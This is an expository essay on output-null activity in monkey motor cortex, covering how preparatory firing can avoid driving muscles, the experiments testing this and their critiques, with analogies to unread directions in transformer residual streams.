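# Output-null activity in motor cortex and unread directions in transformers

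## Readouts, null spaces and the question of content

Motor cortex is a region on the brain's surface that helps control voluntary movement. Its neurons send signals to the spinal cord, where other neurons drive the muscles. Output-null activity is firing in a population of neurons that leaves the response of some downstream system unchanged, typically because the effects of different neurons on that system cancel out. Neuroscientists used the idea to explain how motor cortex can prepare a movement without causing it. In transformers, the artificial neural networks behind current language models, some patterns of activity likewise make no difference to a given later stage, and researchers can inspect the connections directly. In both cases, a pattern is null only for a particular downstream system at a particular time. It may matter a good deal to another system, or to the same one a moment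 later.

The idea is based on the observation that neurons in motor cortex, and in premotor cortex just in front of it, are active well before a movement starts. Churchland (2024), in *When preparation pays off*, gives the example of a person reaching for an afternoon snack. Neuroscientists call this firing preparatory activity when it precedes a movement and is specific to it. *The equilibrium point hypothesis revisited* (2026), a critique of one theory of motor control, cites evidence that preparatory activity varies with the direction, amplitude and speed of the coming movement.

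Yet the muscles stay inactive, which is puzzling because both areas project to the spinal cord, as Lebedev (2017) points out in *Cortical activity in the null space*, a commentary on the monkey experiments that made the null-space explanation prominent. The older explanation is that preparatory activity is a subthreshold version of the activity during movement, the same kind of signal but too weak to make a muscle contract. Lebedev describes this explanation as standard, and *Cortical Preparatory Activity* (Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues, 2010) calls it a "common assumption". On the null-space explanation, preparatory activity can be strong, provided that it lies in combinations of firing that cancel before they reach the muscles.

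### A weighted sum and what it leaves out

Suppose an experimenter counts the spikes (the brief electrical pulses by which neurons signal) that each of three neurons emits in 10 milliseconds, and gets 1, 2 and 0. *Computation Through Neural Population Dynamics* (Vyas, Golub and colleagues, 2020) treats such a list as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. With N neurons, the space has N dimensions, and the point is a vector that describes the whole population's activity at that time. Researchers often work with firing rates instead of raw counts, but they have to infer the rates because only the spikes are observable.

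A reader, in the sense used here, is any system that takes this activity as input. It may be a muscle, another brain area, a decoder running on a computer or a later layer of an artificial network, and the word implies no understanding on its part. The readout is the mapping by which a reader turns the activity into its own response. In the simplest case the mapping is a weighted sum. Let n be the vector of N firing rates and m the vector of activations of M muscles. Then

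m = Wn

where W is a matrix with M rows and N columns. Each row belongs to one muscle and holds the weights with which the N neurons count towards its activation. A real muscle sits several steps downstream of cortex and does not respond in a perfectly linear way, so the equation is an approximation.

The null space of W is the set of all changes v for which Wv = 0. Adding such a change to the population's activity gives W(n + v) = Wn + Wv = Wn, and the muscles do exactly what they did before. The row space of W is the set of all patterns that result from scaling the rows of W and adding them together. Both are subspaces, meaning sets of activity patterns that one can build from a few chosen directions, and they lie at right angles to each other. Any activity pattern therefore splits in just one way into a row-space part and a null-space part, and only the row-space part affects m. Neuroscientists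 call the directions in the row space output-potent dimensions and the directions in the null space output-null dimensions. (A slanted direction, with a part in each, also alters the output. Reserving "potent" for the row space is a convention that keeps the two parts separate.)

In a simple example, two neurons, each with weight 1, drive one muscle, so W = (1, 1) and the muscle's activation is the sum of the two rates.

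| Firing rates | Muscle activation | Row-space part | Null-space part |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 20) | 30 | (15, 15) | (−5, 5) |
| (25, 5) | 30 | (15, 15) | (10, −10) |
| (15, 25) | 40 | (20, 20) | (−5, 5) |

Going from (10, 20) to (25, 5) changes the rates by (+15, −15). The muscle gains 15 from one neuron and loses 15 from the other, so the change is null. Going from (10, 20) to (15, 25) raises each rate by only 5, but the two increases add up and the activation rises to 40. In the table, (10, 20) and (15, 25) have the same null-space part and differ only in the part that the muscle responds to. The negative entries are components of a pattern, not firing rates, which cannot be negative.

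Both neurons take part in both dimensions. The first neuron's rate rises by 15 in the step that leaves the muscle's activation unchanged, and by 5 in the step that makes the muscle contract harder. The two neurons have equal influence on the muscle, but an experimenter who recorded only the first would see rates of 10, 15 and 25 go with activations of 30, 40 and 30, and might conclude that it had little to do with the muscle. "Null" describes a pattern of activity across cells, and a single neuron would be null by itself only if its weight were zero for every muscle. The null-space explanation does not require any such neurons, so it does not require separate groups of cells for preparing and moving.

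The change (+15, −15) is null for the muscle, but not for every reader. If a second reader takes input from the same two neurons with weights (1, −1), its response goes from −10 to 20. For this reader, the null changes are those that raise or lower both rates by the same amount, and those changes drive the muscle. No nonzero change is null for both readers, because W now has two rows pointing in different directions and its row space fills the whole plane.

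### Why null dimensions exist, and whether the brain uses them

When neurons outnumber muscles, a linear readout must have null dimensions. The row space of W has at most M dimensions, so the null space has at least N − M. Hennig, Golub and colleagues (2018), in *Constraints on neural redundancy*, put the number of muscles in the arm and hand at around thirty. Tens of thousands of spinal neurons control these muscles, and millions of neurons in primary motor cortex and other motor areas influence the spinal neurons. A linear readout from a million neurons to thirty muscles would have at least 999,970 null dimensions.

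This is arithmetic, though, and would hold even if preparation worked in an entirely different way. On the older, subthreshold explanation, an animal could prepare by moving part of the way along the output-potent dimension and stopping short of the level that causes movement. If the muscle in the two-neuron example contracts only when its sum exceeds 35, then (10, 20) produces no movement and (15, 25) does. The null dimension would still exist but play no part in preparation. Darlington and Lisberger (2020), in *Mechanisms that allow cortical preparatory activity without inappropriate movement*, propose another explanation for the eye movements with which monkeys follow a moving target. On their account, the relevant cortical area sets the gain, which is how strongly the eyes respond to visual motion. Raising the gain in advance causes no movement as long as there is nothing to follow. They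 regard their recordings as evidence against the null-space explanation in that system.

The counting argument is also weaker than it looks, because a population's activity does not vary freely across all N dimensions. Vyas and colleagues note that in many brain areas, ten to twenty dimensions can capture nearly all the variance in a recording of a hundred neurons. If activity stays within fifteen dimensions and thirty muscles read it, none of the fifteen is guaranteed to be null. Whether any is null depends on how the readout is oriented relative to the patterns the population produces, and on how much the weights of different muscles overlap. Even if there are null dimensions, the activity in them may not be free to vary. Hennig and colleagues found that in monkeys controlling a computer cursor, null activity was coupled to the activity that moved the cursor.

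Finding that much of the activity in motor cortex is output-null would not, on its own, be evidence of any special arrangement, because this could happen by chance. If 100 neurons drive 30 muscles through independent weights, an activity pattern pointing in a random direction will on average have 70 per cent of its squared length in the null space. The null-space explanation makes the more specific prediction that activity should be more nearly confined to null dimensions while the animal waits than while it moves.

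Testing that prediction requires some knowledge of W, which nobody fully has for natural movement. Hennig and colleagues say this is the usual obstacle to studying redundancy in neural activity, and Koh, Ma and colleagues (2023) still describe the cortical patterns that directly drive muscles as "unresolved". Researchers therefore infer the readout in different ways, and some inferences are stronger than others. For example, *Cortical sculpting of a rhythmic motor program*, a 2025 study of mice stepping over obstacles, found that the dominant factors in motor cortex (patterns of activity shared across many neurons) did not resemble motor commands. It concludes that these factors are output-null and that the descending commands are much smaller. That is a reasonable reading, but it infers what the muscles receive from what the activity looks like, and a downstream reader can in principle respond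 to a signal that looks nothing like its own output.

### Reading and writing in a transformer

A transformer's weights can be inspected directly. A transformer language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. At each token position it maintains a vector called the residual stream, which begins as a numerical code for the token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing and the layers communicate only through it. A layer reads the stream by multiplying it by a matrix of weights, computes a new vector from the result, and writes by adding that vector to the stream, which goes from x to x + F(x). Attention layers contain several heads, each of which moves information from the streams at earlier positions to the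 stream at the current one. Feed-forward layers work on one position at a time. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a further function converts the scores into probabilities (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). The unembedding maps the stream to token scores much as W maps firing rates to muscle activity.

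A transformer thus has many readers, and they act at different times. Elhage and colleagues point out that whatever one layer writes stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it, so a direction that is null for the next layer may still matter to a much later one. The counting argument also gives different results for different readers. Attention heads often work with only 64 or 128 dimensions. A head has three sets of reading weights, so if the stream has 1,000 dimensions, a 64-dimensional head can respond along at most 192 of them, and at least 808 are null for it. The unembedding usually has more outputs than the stream has dimensions, because vocabularies are large, so counting does not guarantee it a null space. However, Elhage and colleagues found that unembeddings mostly interact with a relatively small fraction of the stream's dimensions, which leaves many directions that have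 almost no effect on the token scores.

Two complications make null directions less clear-cut in transformers. The first is normalization, in which the model rescales the stream before each layer reads it. Ferrando and colleagues explain that one can fold this step into the reading weights only by treating the scale factor as a constant. The factor is not quite constant, because a large change along a null direction makes the whole vector longer, and the rescaling then shrinks everything else in it. The second complication is recent. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes language models that carry several parallel residual streams. Each layer reads a weighted mixture of them, and the model computes the mixing weights from the streams' current contents, so a layer's null directions can vary from one input to the next. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), a study of this type of design, notes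 that most existing methods for interpreting transformers assume a single stream and do not apply directly.

### Content that depends on a reader

Neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers routinely say that activity represents things, such as a planned reach or the grammatical number of a noun. One family of views in philosophy ties such claims to what happens downstream, in readers that philosophers usually call "consumers". The simplest version, called readout-relative content here, is that a state represents whatever its readers extract from it and act on. For the muscle with weights (1, 1), the patterns (10, 20) and (25, 5) are interchangeable. Both have the same content, roughly "contract to 30", and the difference between them has none. That difference does have content relative to the reader with weights (1, −1), because it changes what that reader does.

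Preparatory activity is a problem for this view. If the null-space explanation is right, then while the animal waits, the muscles respond to none of the activity that distinguishes one planned movement from another, so that activity has no content relative to the muscles at that time. But an experimenter can use it to predict which way the arm is about to go, and it seems odd to deny that it has anything to do with the reach. A defender of the view might look for another reader, such as a different brain area that responds to the activity during the wait. Or the relevant reader might be the muscles at a later time, since Churchland suggests that inputs can alter motor cortex in ways that have no immediate effect on its output but help to produce the output that follows. It may also have been a mistake to describe preparatory activity as a representation at all. The title of the 2010 paper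 by Churchland and colleagues contrasts representing movement with being the "first cog in a dynamical machine".

These replies all depend on facts about particular readers at particular times, so none of them helps with activity that never has a reader. For example, a direction in a residual stream may vary with some feature of the text even though neither the later layers nor the unembedding respond to it. A researcher may still be able to train a decoder, called a probe, to recover the feature from that direction. Either such activity represents nothing, however accurate the probe is, or something other than a reader gives it content.

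## Monkeys waiting to reach: the 2014 test of the null-space hypothesis

In 2013 nobody had yet tested the null-space explanation directly on arm movements. Researchers had begun to find problems with the older rival explanations.

### A threshold, a gate or a change of gain

Spinal motor neurons have a firing threshold, but evidence suggests that it is not what separates preparing from moving. If preparatory activity were a subthreshold version of movement activity, a neuron that fires most before leftward reaches should also fire most during them. A monkey whose neurons are already firing fast when the signal to move arrives should also start sooner, since the activity has less far to rise. *The roles of monkey M1 neuron classes in movement preparation and execution* (Kaufman, Churchland and Shenoy, 2013) cites evidence against both predictions, some of it from *Prior information in motor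 and premotor cortex* (Crammond and Kalaska, 2000). A neuron's preferred reaches before movement are almost uncorrelated with its preferred reaches during movement, and higher firing rates do not go with shorter reaction times.

The second explanation is that a gate, a set of inhibitory neurons, blocks the output of motor cortex during the wait and lets it through afterwards. If the gate were in primary motor cortex, its neurons would fire fast while the monkey waited and pause when the arm moved. Kaufman and colleagues looked for such neurons among 170 recorded in two monkeys. They subtracted each neuron's firing rate during preparation from its rate around movement onset and divided by the larger of the two, so a neuron that fell silent during movement would score −1. Only 6 per cent of neurons in one monkey and 14 per cent in the other scored below −0.5, meaning that their rate more than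 halved. These neurons were the tail of a broad distribution, not a separate group. Inhibitory neurons tend to produce briefer spikes than excitatory ones, so the researchers also sorted the cells by spike width. The narrow-spiking cells were, if anything, less likely to pause. The same laboratory had earlier searched dorsal premotor cortex, the part of premotor cortex most involved in planning reaches, and found no gate there either.

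Spike width is an imperfect guide to cell type, especially in motor areas, where some large excitatory cells that project to the spinal cord also have narrow spikes (Soteropoulos, 2018, *Corticospinal gating during action preparation and movement in the primate motor cortex*). Kaufman and colleagues accept that they could have missed a rare or hard-to-record class of gating cells, and they do not rule out a gate in the spinal cord.

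The third possibility is a change of gain, in which the whole path from cortex to muscle becomes less responsive during the wait and recovers in time for the movement. *Cortical activity in the null space* (Kaufman, Churchland and colleagues, 2014), which tested the null-space explanation, starts from the observation that synapses do not change radically within milliseconds. The connections themselves are therefore unlikely to be switched off and on. Other inputs could still make the spinal neurons harder to excite, and there is evidence of something like this in humans. A magnetic pulse over motor cortex makes a muscle twitch, and Soteropoulos cites many experiments in which the twitch is smaller while people wait to move.

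The purpose of this reduction is less clear. *Action Selection and Motor Decision Making* (2022), a review of magnetic-stimulation studies, reports that it is stronger in the muscles about to be used, and that researchers first thought it prevented premature movement. But in *Selective Suppression of Local Interneuron Circuits in Human Motor Cortex* (2018), people who showed more suppression reacted slightly faster, which would be unexpected if suppression held movement back. A partial loss of gain is also compatible with the null-space explanation, since cancellation could remove most of the preparatory activity's effect on the muscles and lower gain could reduce the rest.

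### Fitting the readout to the movement

Kaufman, Churchland and colleagues trained two monkeys on a "maze" version of the delayed-reach task. As the 2013 paper describes it, the monkey first touched and looked at a central spot on a screen. A target then appeared, often with barriers around it and sometimes with decoy targets that the monkey could not reach. After a delay of up to a second, the central spot vanished and the monkey had to reach quickly for the target without hitting a barrier. One monkey performed 27 versions of the task and the other 108, so the reaches differed in direction, length and curvature. The analysis needed this variety because it compares neural and muscle activity across many different movements.

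The researchers recorded neurons in dorsal premotor and primary motor cortex, together with the electrical activity of arm and shoulder muscles. During the delay, neural activity differed between planned reaches, but muscle activity barely changed. In the 2013 recordings, muscle activity was also typically flat while the monkeys waited, with rare, very weak changes.

The researchers next estimated the readout matrix W. Such an experiment cannot supply enough data to estimate a weight for every pair of neuron and muscle, so they first reduced the neural activity to six patterns and the muscle activity to three. They did this with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of recordings varies most. W then had three rows and six columns, leaving only 18 weights to estimate. They used linear regression to find the weights with which the six neural patterns best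 reproduce the three muscle patterns.

Only data from the movement period went into this fit. The researchers then held W fixed and applied it to the delay.

The order matters because the neurons vary during the delay while the muscles do not. If W were fitted to both periods at once, the regression would favour weights that make the neural variation cancel, and preparatory activity would look output-null largely because of the fitting procedure. Fitting W to movement alone avoids this bias. In the two-neuron example, suppose the movement data yield weights of (1, 1). If the neurons fire at (10, 20) before one reach and (20, 10) before another, the readout is 30 both times, which is consistent with the null-space explanation. If they fire at (10, 10) and (15, 15), the readout is 20 and then 30. It would then predict a difference in muscle activity that does not occur, and some other explanation,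 such as a threshold or a gate, would have to account for the stillness.

The number of dimensions does not bias the test towards the hypothesis either. With six neural dimensions and three muscle dimensions, the null space and the output-potent space have three dimensions each, so activity unrelated to the readout would, on average, split evenly between them.

### What the ratios show

The main measure was a tuning ratio, which compares tuning in the output-null dimensions with tuning in the output-potent dimensions during preparation. Tuning is how much the activity differs from one reach to another. A ratio of 1 means that preparatory tuning is not biased toward the null dimensions.

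| Activity in | Reader | Tuning ratio during preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Premotor and primary motor cortex | Muscles | 2.8 to 8.2, mean 4.5 |
| The same, on single trials | Muscles | 2.1 and 2.7 |
| Dorsal premotor cortex | Primary motor cortex | 2.3 |
| Primary motor cortex | Dorsal premotor cortex | 1.1 |

The single-trial ratios can be used to check whether averaging created the apparent cancellation. If the first neuron's rate rose by 10 before half of the reaches to one target, and the second neuron's rate fell by 10 before the other half, the average would show a rise of 5 and a fall of 5. These would cancel, although nothing cancelled on any individual trial. The single-trial ratios are lower than the averaged ones, as expected, because random variation in firing affects null and potent dimensions alike and pulls the ratio towards 1. They are still at least double what chance would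 give.

A ratio well above 1 could also arise without cancellation if the cells active during the delay had weights close to zero. Kaufman, Churchland and colleagues attribute about 96 per cent of the effect to cancellation. Mostly the same cells therefore take part in preparing and in moving, but they fire in different combinations.

The third row of the table shows the same analysis with primary motor cortex in place of the muscles. Dorsal premotor cortex sends many connections to primary motor cortex and is more active during preparation. The researchers fitted a readout that predicts primary motor activity from premotor activity during movement, then applied it to the delay. Premotor preparatory activity was 2.3 times as strongly tuned in the dimensions the readout doesn't use as in those it does. They estimated that this accounts for more than 75 per cent of the drop in preparatory activity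 between the two areas. When they fitted the readout in the reverse direction, from primary motor to premotor cortex, the ratio was 1.1.

The reverse result is a useful control. The same method, applied to the same two areas in the same monkeys, produced almost no effect, so the method does not make preparatory activity look output-null in every case. The result also fits the purpose of the proposed mechanism. Preparatory activity is weaker in primary motor cortex than in premotor cortex, so there is no drop in the reverse direction to explain.

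### What cancellation left unexplained

A ratio of 4.5 still leaves some tuning in the output-potent dimensions, yet the muscles stay still. Some of this tuning may come from small errors in the fitted weights W, which would make truly null activity appear to lie in the potent dimensions and the measured ratio come out too low. Some of it may be real, in which case something between cortex and muscle must stop it from reaching the muscles. Nearly a quarter of the drop from premotor to primary motor cortex may also need another explanation.

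Prut and Fetz (1999), in *Primate spinal interneurons show pre-movement instructed delay activity*, found that spinal interneurons, which connect other neurons within the cord, are active while a monkey waits for the signal to move. Kaufman and colleagues describe this activity as modest compared with that in cortex, and also cite evidence that inhibition in the cord rises during preparation. If the interneurons get their activity from motor cortex, then the cortical signal is not null for all cells below the brain, and whatever keeps the muscles still would act at a later stage. Cancellation could occur there too, or a spinal gate could block the signal.

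The regression also treats all cortical cells alike, whether or not they project to the spinal cord. Soteropoulos identified 110 cells that do, by stimulating the nerve fibres that run from cortex to the cord and checking which cortical cells fired in response. Sixteen of these also had a measurable, short-delay effect on a muscle, which indicates a direct connection to its motor neurons. He recorded the cells while two monkeys waited about a second before reaching to squeeze a pair of levers. During the delay, the 16 became more active as a group, while the other projecting cells were, as a group, somewhat less active than before the trial's cue. The average rates showed these differences only after he standardized each cell's firing against its own baseline.

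Surprisingly, the cells with the most direct route to the muscles are more active while the muscles are still. The falling activity of other cells could cancel this rise, or the rise could stay below a threshold. The reaction times give some support to the threshold explanation. Before fast reactions, the direct cells were more active than before slow ones, and the remaining projecting cells were less suppressed. This is what we would expect from a threshold or a brake, and it is the opposite of the human result in *Selective Suppression*. Soteropoulos concludes that his results support some gating in primary motor cortex but do not rule out the null-space explanation, since both mechanisms could operate together. He also suggests that the maze task might have hidden a gate because its delays varied from zero to one second, and in humans the amount of suppression depends on the length of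 the wait.

Rising and falling signals can cancel only if they meet somewhere. *Corticospinal neuron subpopulations with opposing dynamics converge to shape spinal interneuron computations* (Sánchez Rivera, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced cortical cells in mice and found that those whose activity increases during a lever push connect to the same spinal interneurons as those whose activity decreases. This wiring would allow opposite changes to offset each other in the spinal cord, but the study examined the push and not the wait before it, so it doesn't show that they do so during preparation.

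Another gap is how activity enters the null space. When a target appears, the population has to move from its resting state to one suited to the coming reach, and it could pass through output-potent dimensions on the way. Kao, Sadabadi and Hennequin (2021), in *Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation*, built a network model in which this happens. Preparatory activity ended up in the null space but strayed outside it early in preparation, and with no additional gate, the simulated hand drifted. The drift disappeared when they penalized premature movement and let the network correct itself through feedback. A simpler scheme without feedback could not contain the drift. Cancellation thus seems to need active control, and the 2014 experiment was not designed to identify what provides it.

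### Lebedev's objections

Lebedev thinks the null-space idea is interesting and possibly important, but he doubts that the experiment establishes it. His first objection is that well-known earlier work is evidence against it. In the 1980s Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues introduced the population vector, in which each neuron in motor cortex contributes an arrow in its preferred direction of movement, with a length that depends on its firing rate. The sum of these arrows tracks the direction of the hand. Like the calculation in the 2014 paper, this is a weighted sum of firing rates. Yet Georgopoulos and colleagues reported that during a delay the summed arrow already points towards the coming movement. If so, at least some preparatory activity lies in dimensions that are output-potent for this sum.

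The conflict is smaller than it first appears. A population vector can point in the right direction even if it is short, and the 2014 results leave room for some preparatory tuning in potent dimensions. Lebedev himself says it is unclear how large the potent part was in the older data, and he proposes running the newer analysis on them. The two studies also used weights for different purposes. Georgopoulos's weights turn firing rates into a direction in space, while those in the 2014 paper turn them into muscle activity, which Lebedev notes Georgopoulos did not try to decode. A pattern can therefore be potent for an experimenter's direction decoder and null for the muscles. That would not remove all the tension, though, because if neurons' preferences before and during movement were uncorrelated, a population vector built from their preferences during movement should have pointed in no consistent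 direction during the delay.

The second objection is that the apparent null space in the 2014 data might reflect gaze and attention rather than the holding back of a movement. Where a monkey looks affects the firing of neurons in both areas. In the 2014 experiment, the monkeys had to keep their eyes on the central spot during the delay and could look elsewhere once it vanished, so a change of gaze between waiting and reaching might have altered the neurons' preferences. Premotor neurons can also follow the focus of attention when it differs from the target of the reach. A signal about attention might be null for the muscles only because they never use it, and its presence during the delay would be weak evidence about how movements are withheld. Lebedev grants that the error could equally be in Georgopoulos's data. Those monkeys could look wherever they liked, and they may have looked at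 the target throughout, which could have made activity in the two periods look more alike than it was.

The design of the 2014 experiment addresses part of this. Because the monkeys looked at the same spot whatever reach they were planning, eye position cannot account for differences between planned reaches during the delay. Attention to the target can account for some of them, but not for differences between a straight and a curved path to the same target. A general shift in the neurons' preferences would not readily explain why the ratio was 2.3 from premotor to primary motor cortex and 1.1 the other way, since gaze affects both areas, unless the effect were much stronger in premotor cortex. However, the design cannot exclude the possibility that gaze distorted W itself. The readout comes from the movement period, when eyes and hand were both free to go to the target, so weights that appear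 to describe the arm may partly describe the eyes. Lebedev proposes making the monkeys hold their gaze during the reach as well, or including eye position as another output of the model.

*Somatosensory input drives membrane potential dynamics in motor cortex* (2026), a study of mice, proposes that some activity just before a movement is sensory feedback from muscles that have already begun to tense. Such feedback is unlikely to explain activity that lasts through a long delay in which muscle recordings are flat, but these recordings cover only the muscles fitted with electrodes.

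Lebedev's third objection is the hardest to answer. He reads Kaufman, Churchland and colleagues as proposing that the fitted weights correspond to actual connections, either from cortex to spinal motor neurons or from premotor to primary motor cortex. But regression only finds correlations. Suppose that neuron A makes a muscle contract and neuron B has no connection to it, but a common input makes A and B rise and fall together during every reach. The movement data are then not enough to tell which neuron drives the muscle. A common fitting method that favors small weights would assign (0.5, 0.5), although the true weights are (1, 0). If A now rises by 10 during the delay and B falls by 10, the fitted readout changes by zero and the activity looks output-null. But A is still pushing the muscle to contract, so a gate or a threshold must be preventing the contraction.

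Real neurons are never so perfectly correlated, and the researchers did check their fit. Lebedev acknowledges that the readout carried over to somewhat different movements from those used to estimate it. But he argues that a common input would carry over too, and that decoders built for brain-computer interfaces often fail when the task changes a lot, for example from walking forwards to walking backwards. Failure to carry over would not be enough to produce the main result, however. A readout that had stopped working during the delay should give arbitrary output, with ratios scattered around 1. A mean of 4.5 would require errors consistently biased towards the null space, as in the example of A and B.

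They might do so if preparation uses patterns of activity that hardly occur during movement. Movement data only weakly constrain the weights for such patterns, and a fitting method that keeps poorly determined weights small will then treat the patterns as null by default. Preparatory and movement activity do occupy largely separate subspaces, so this is a real possibility. Reducing the recordings to six dimensions adds more uncertainty, because principal component analysis keeps the patterns that vary most and could discard a small signal that strongly affects the muscles.

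More recordings of the same kind would not settle whether W describes real connections. In *A vector calculus for neural computation in the cerebellum*, Fakharian and colleagues (2025) similarly object that null-space research in general takes its weights from a model fitted to behaviour. Researchers could instead measure the weights causally or study a reader, such as a brain-computer interface, whose weights the experimenter has set.

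## How preparatory activity shapes the later movement

Cancellation explains how a monkey can prepare a reach without moving, but not what the preparation is for. The main proposal is that preparatory activity affects the muscles later and indirectly. Neurons in motor cortex excite and inhibit one another, so the population's activity at one moment partly determines its activity at the next. On the initial-state account, preparation sets the state from which this process starts, and the activity that drives the movement develops from that state. Churchland compares this to the way an object's initial position and velocity determine its path.

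### A null dimension that produces output later

Suppose the activity of motor cortex has only two dimensions, p and q. The muscle's readout is p alone, so q is output-null. During a movement, the two change according to

dp/dt = ωq
dq/dt = −ωp

where ω sets the speed of the process. If preparation has brought the network to p = 0 and q = c, the solution is p = c sin(ωt) and q = c cos(ωt). The output is zero at first, rises to c after a quarter of a cycle and then falls again. With a cycle of 400 milliseconds, c = 10 gives a peak of 10 after 100 milliseconds, and c = −10 gives an equal output in the opposite direction. At time zero the muscle's response is the same in both cases.

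Something has to hold this state in place while the animal waits, or q would immediately begin to drive p. A constant input of −ωc to p would do this by cancelling ωq. Removing that input starts the movement.

In a linear system, the activity during movement is a weighted sum of a few component patterns, and the initial state fixes the weights. The account therefore predicts that a neuron's firing rate during preparation will vary with the strength of these population-wide patterns in the coming movement, even if it is only weakly related to the same neuron's firing during that movement. Churchland and colleagues tested this in 2010 with three monkeys whose reaches varied in speed or in path. Individual neurons' preferences before and during movement were only weakly correlated, with averages between 0.06 and 0.21 across four data sets. But in nearly every comparison, the population's movement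 patterns predicted preparatory firing better than did the reach's endpoint, speed or full time course, or the activity of the muscles.

The researchers predicted each neuron's preparatory rates from patterns found in the other neurons, and tested the predictions on reaches left out of the fit. The predictions kept at least 94 per cent of their accuracy when the movement patterns came only from activity after the arm had begun to move, so the result was not due to preparatory activity lingering into the movement period.

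### Separate subspaces with a link between them

In the two-variable example, movement uses q as much as p, so the dimension used for preparation is also a movement dimension. Likewise, in most models of motor cortex, preparatory activity avoided the few dimensions that drive the muscles but stayed inside the larger space that activity occupies during movement.

In 2016 several of the same researchers reported that monkey motor cortex works differently. They recorded 127 neurons in one monkey and 98 in another while the animals reached to eight targets after a delay. For every pair of neurons, they measured how similarly the two responded across the different reaches, first during preparation and then during movement. The correlations during preparation predicted almost nothing about those during movement, with R-squared values of 0.11 and 0.09, so two neurons that responded alike while the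 monkey waited could respond in unrelated ways a few hundred milliseconds later. Most neurons were active in both periods, as in the 2014 experiment, so the change was not due to different cells taking over.

To measure the overlap between the two subspaces, the researchers found the ten dimensions that captured the most variance during preparation and, separately, the ten that captured the most during movement. Their alignment index is the preparatory variance captured by the movement dimensions, divided by the amount captured by the preparatory dimensions. It ranges from 0, when the subspaces are at right angles, to 1, when they overlap completely. In the example with p and q, the index would be 1. In both monkeys it was close to 0. It was also lower than for dimensions drawn at random from the space the neural activity occupied, so high dimensionality alone does not explain the separation.

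The researchers ran the same analysis on four existing models. In one, neurons encoded features of the arm's motion. Another was a simple dynamical system, and the other two were recurrent networks, in which the units' outputs feed back as inputs. All four produced units that resembled real neurons, but none reproduced the near-orthogonal subspaces. Three of them kept preparatory activity out of the output-potent dimensions, so a model can satisfy the null-space explanation without reproducing those subspaces.

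The two kinds of activity are nevertheless related. The researchers fitted a linear map from two preparatory dimensions, measured before the signal to move, to four movement dimensions, measured 100 milliseconds after the movement began. The map had R-squared values of 0.95 and 0.97 and also worked for reaches left out of the fit. This is weaker evidence for the initial-state account than it seems, because the eight targets lay evenly around a circle. If activity in both periods varies smoothly with direction, a linear map will fit well whether or not the preparatory activity produces the movement activity.

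The example fits these findings if a third variable, s, holds the plan while p and q stay at zero. When the movement is due, a gate opens briefly, s drives q to the value c, and s then decays while p and q go through their cycle. If the gate closes too soon, s doesn't reach q, and if it stays open too long, s keeps driving the movement instead of only starting it. The 2016 work included a model of this kind, with an alignment index of 0.04.

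*Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation*, a modelling study by Kao, Sadabadi and Hennequin, offers another explanation of the separation between preparatory and movement activity. In both monkeys and the model networks, activity grows sharply when movement begins. If activity kept growing along its initial direction, it would never stop growing, so in a stable network it has to turn away from that direction as it grows. When the researchers rebuilt the networks to perform the same reaches without this growth, preparatory and movement activity overlapped more. The separation also depended on feedback that corrected the preparatory state. With a constant input instead of this feedback, the overlap was close to that of random subspaces.

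Near-orthogonality does not prove the null-space explanation. Dimensions at right angles to all movement activity must also be at right angles to a readout estimated from that activity, but, as discussed earlier, such an estimate can miss a muscle's real weights on patterns that rarely occur during movement. *Brain-wide dynamics linking sensation to action during decision-making*, a 2024 study of licking in mice, ties its definition of movement dimensions more closely to a reader by using those in which a region's activity most resembles activity in the nuclei that drive licking. Resemblance does not establish a connection, but the comparison is at least with cells close to the muscles.

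### Reaches without an imposed delay

In these experiments the monkeys wait because the experimenter makes them, so delay activity might be a way of withholding the movement, or a useful but optional step that the brain skips when the movement must start quickly. Lara, Elsayed and colleagues (2018), in *Conservation of preparatory neural events in monkey motor cortex*, compared three versions of the same eight reaches. In the first, the monkey waited for a signal. In the second, it could start whenever it liked, but the reward grew the longer it waited, up to 1.2 seconds. In the third, the target moved rapidly outwards as soon as it appeared, and the monkey had to intercept it before it left the screen.

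They recorded 129 neurons in one monkey and 172 in the other. Using only data from the first version of the task, they found twelve preparatory dimensions and twelve movement dimensions at right angles to them. In one monkey, the preparatory dimensions captured 80 per cent of the variance during the delay and 3 per cent during movement, and the figures for the other monkey were similar. They then looked for activity in the same dimensions during the other two versions.

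When the monkeys chose their own moment, preparatory activity strengthened as the movement approached. It should have weakened if it served to hold the arm back. With the moving target, the monkeys had no time to prepare in advance, yet they reacted about 45 milliseconds faster than after a delay. Preparatory activity still appeared, beginning 33 milliseconds before movement activity in one monkey and 42 in the other. Just before movement, the pattern of preparatory states across the eight directions was much the same as after a long delay, with correlations of 0.99 and 0.91 in the two main preparatory dimensions.

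So preparation does not require a long wait, and it can overlap with the start of movement activity. The timing is consistent with the idea that the muscles respond only to the movement dimensions. Activity in those dimensions began on average 21 milliseconds before muscle activity, which leaves enough time for signals to travel from cortex to muscle. These results are averages over many trials, and Lara and colleagues did not record enough neurons at once to follow preparation on individual trials. They did find the same sequence when they used only the faster half of the reaches.

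An experimenter has to disrupt preparatory activity to show that it contributes to the movement, because neither the order of events nor the linear map shows this. Churchland and colleagues cite a 2007 experiment by Churchland and Shenoy in which disrupting preparatory activity made the movement start later. Lara and colleagues describe the effect as the loss of the time that a delay period normally saves. The initial-state account predicts this effect, because a network knocked out of its prepared state needs time to return to it. The result also counts against the idea that preparatory activity is a by-product with no effect on the movement. But a later start does not show that the preparatory state determines which movement follows, because disruption would also cause a later start if preparation merely made the network quicker to respond.

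### Null now and never read

In the original two-variable example, q is null for the muscle at time zero but affects it within milliseconds. Other null activity might never affect the muscle. We can show the difference by adding a third variable, r, which decays exponentially (dr/dt = −r/τ) and doesn't influence p or q. The table shows what happens after release from four starting states, with the same 400-millisecond cycle as before.

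| Starting state (p, q, r) | Muscle output at once | Muscle output after 100 ms |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 10, 0) | 0 | 10 |
| (0, −10, 0) | 0 | −10 |
| (0, 10, 5) | 0 | 10 |
| (0, 0, 5) | 0 | 0 |

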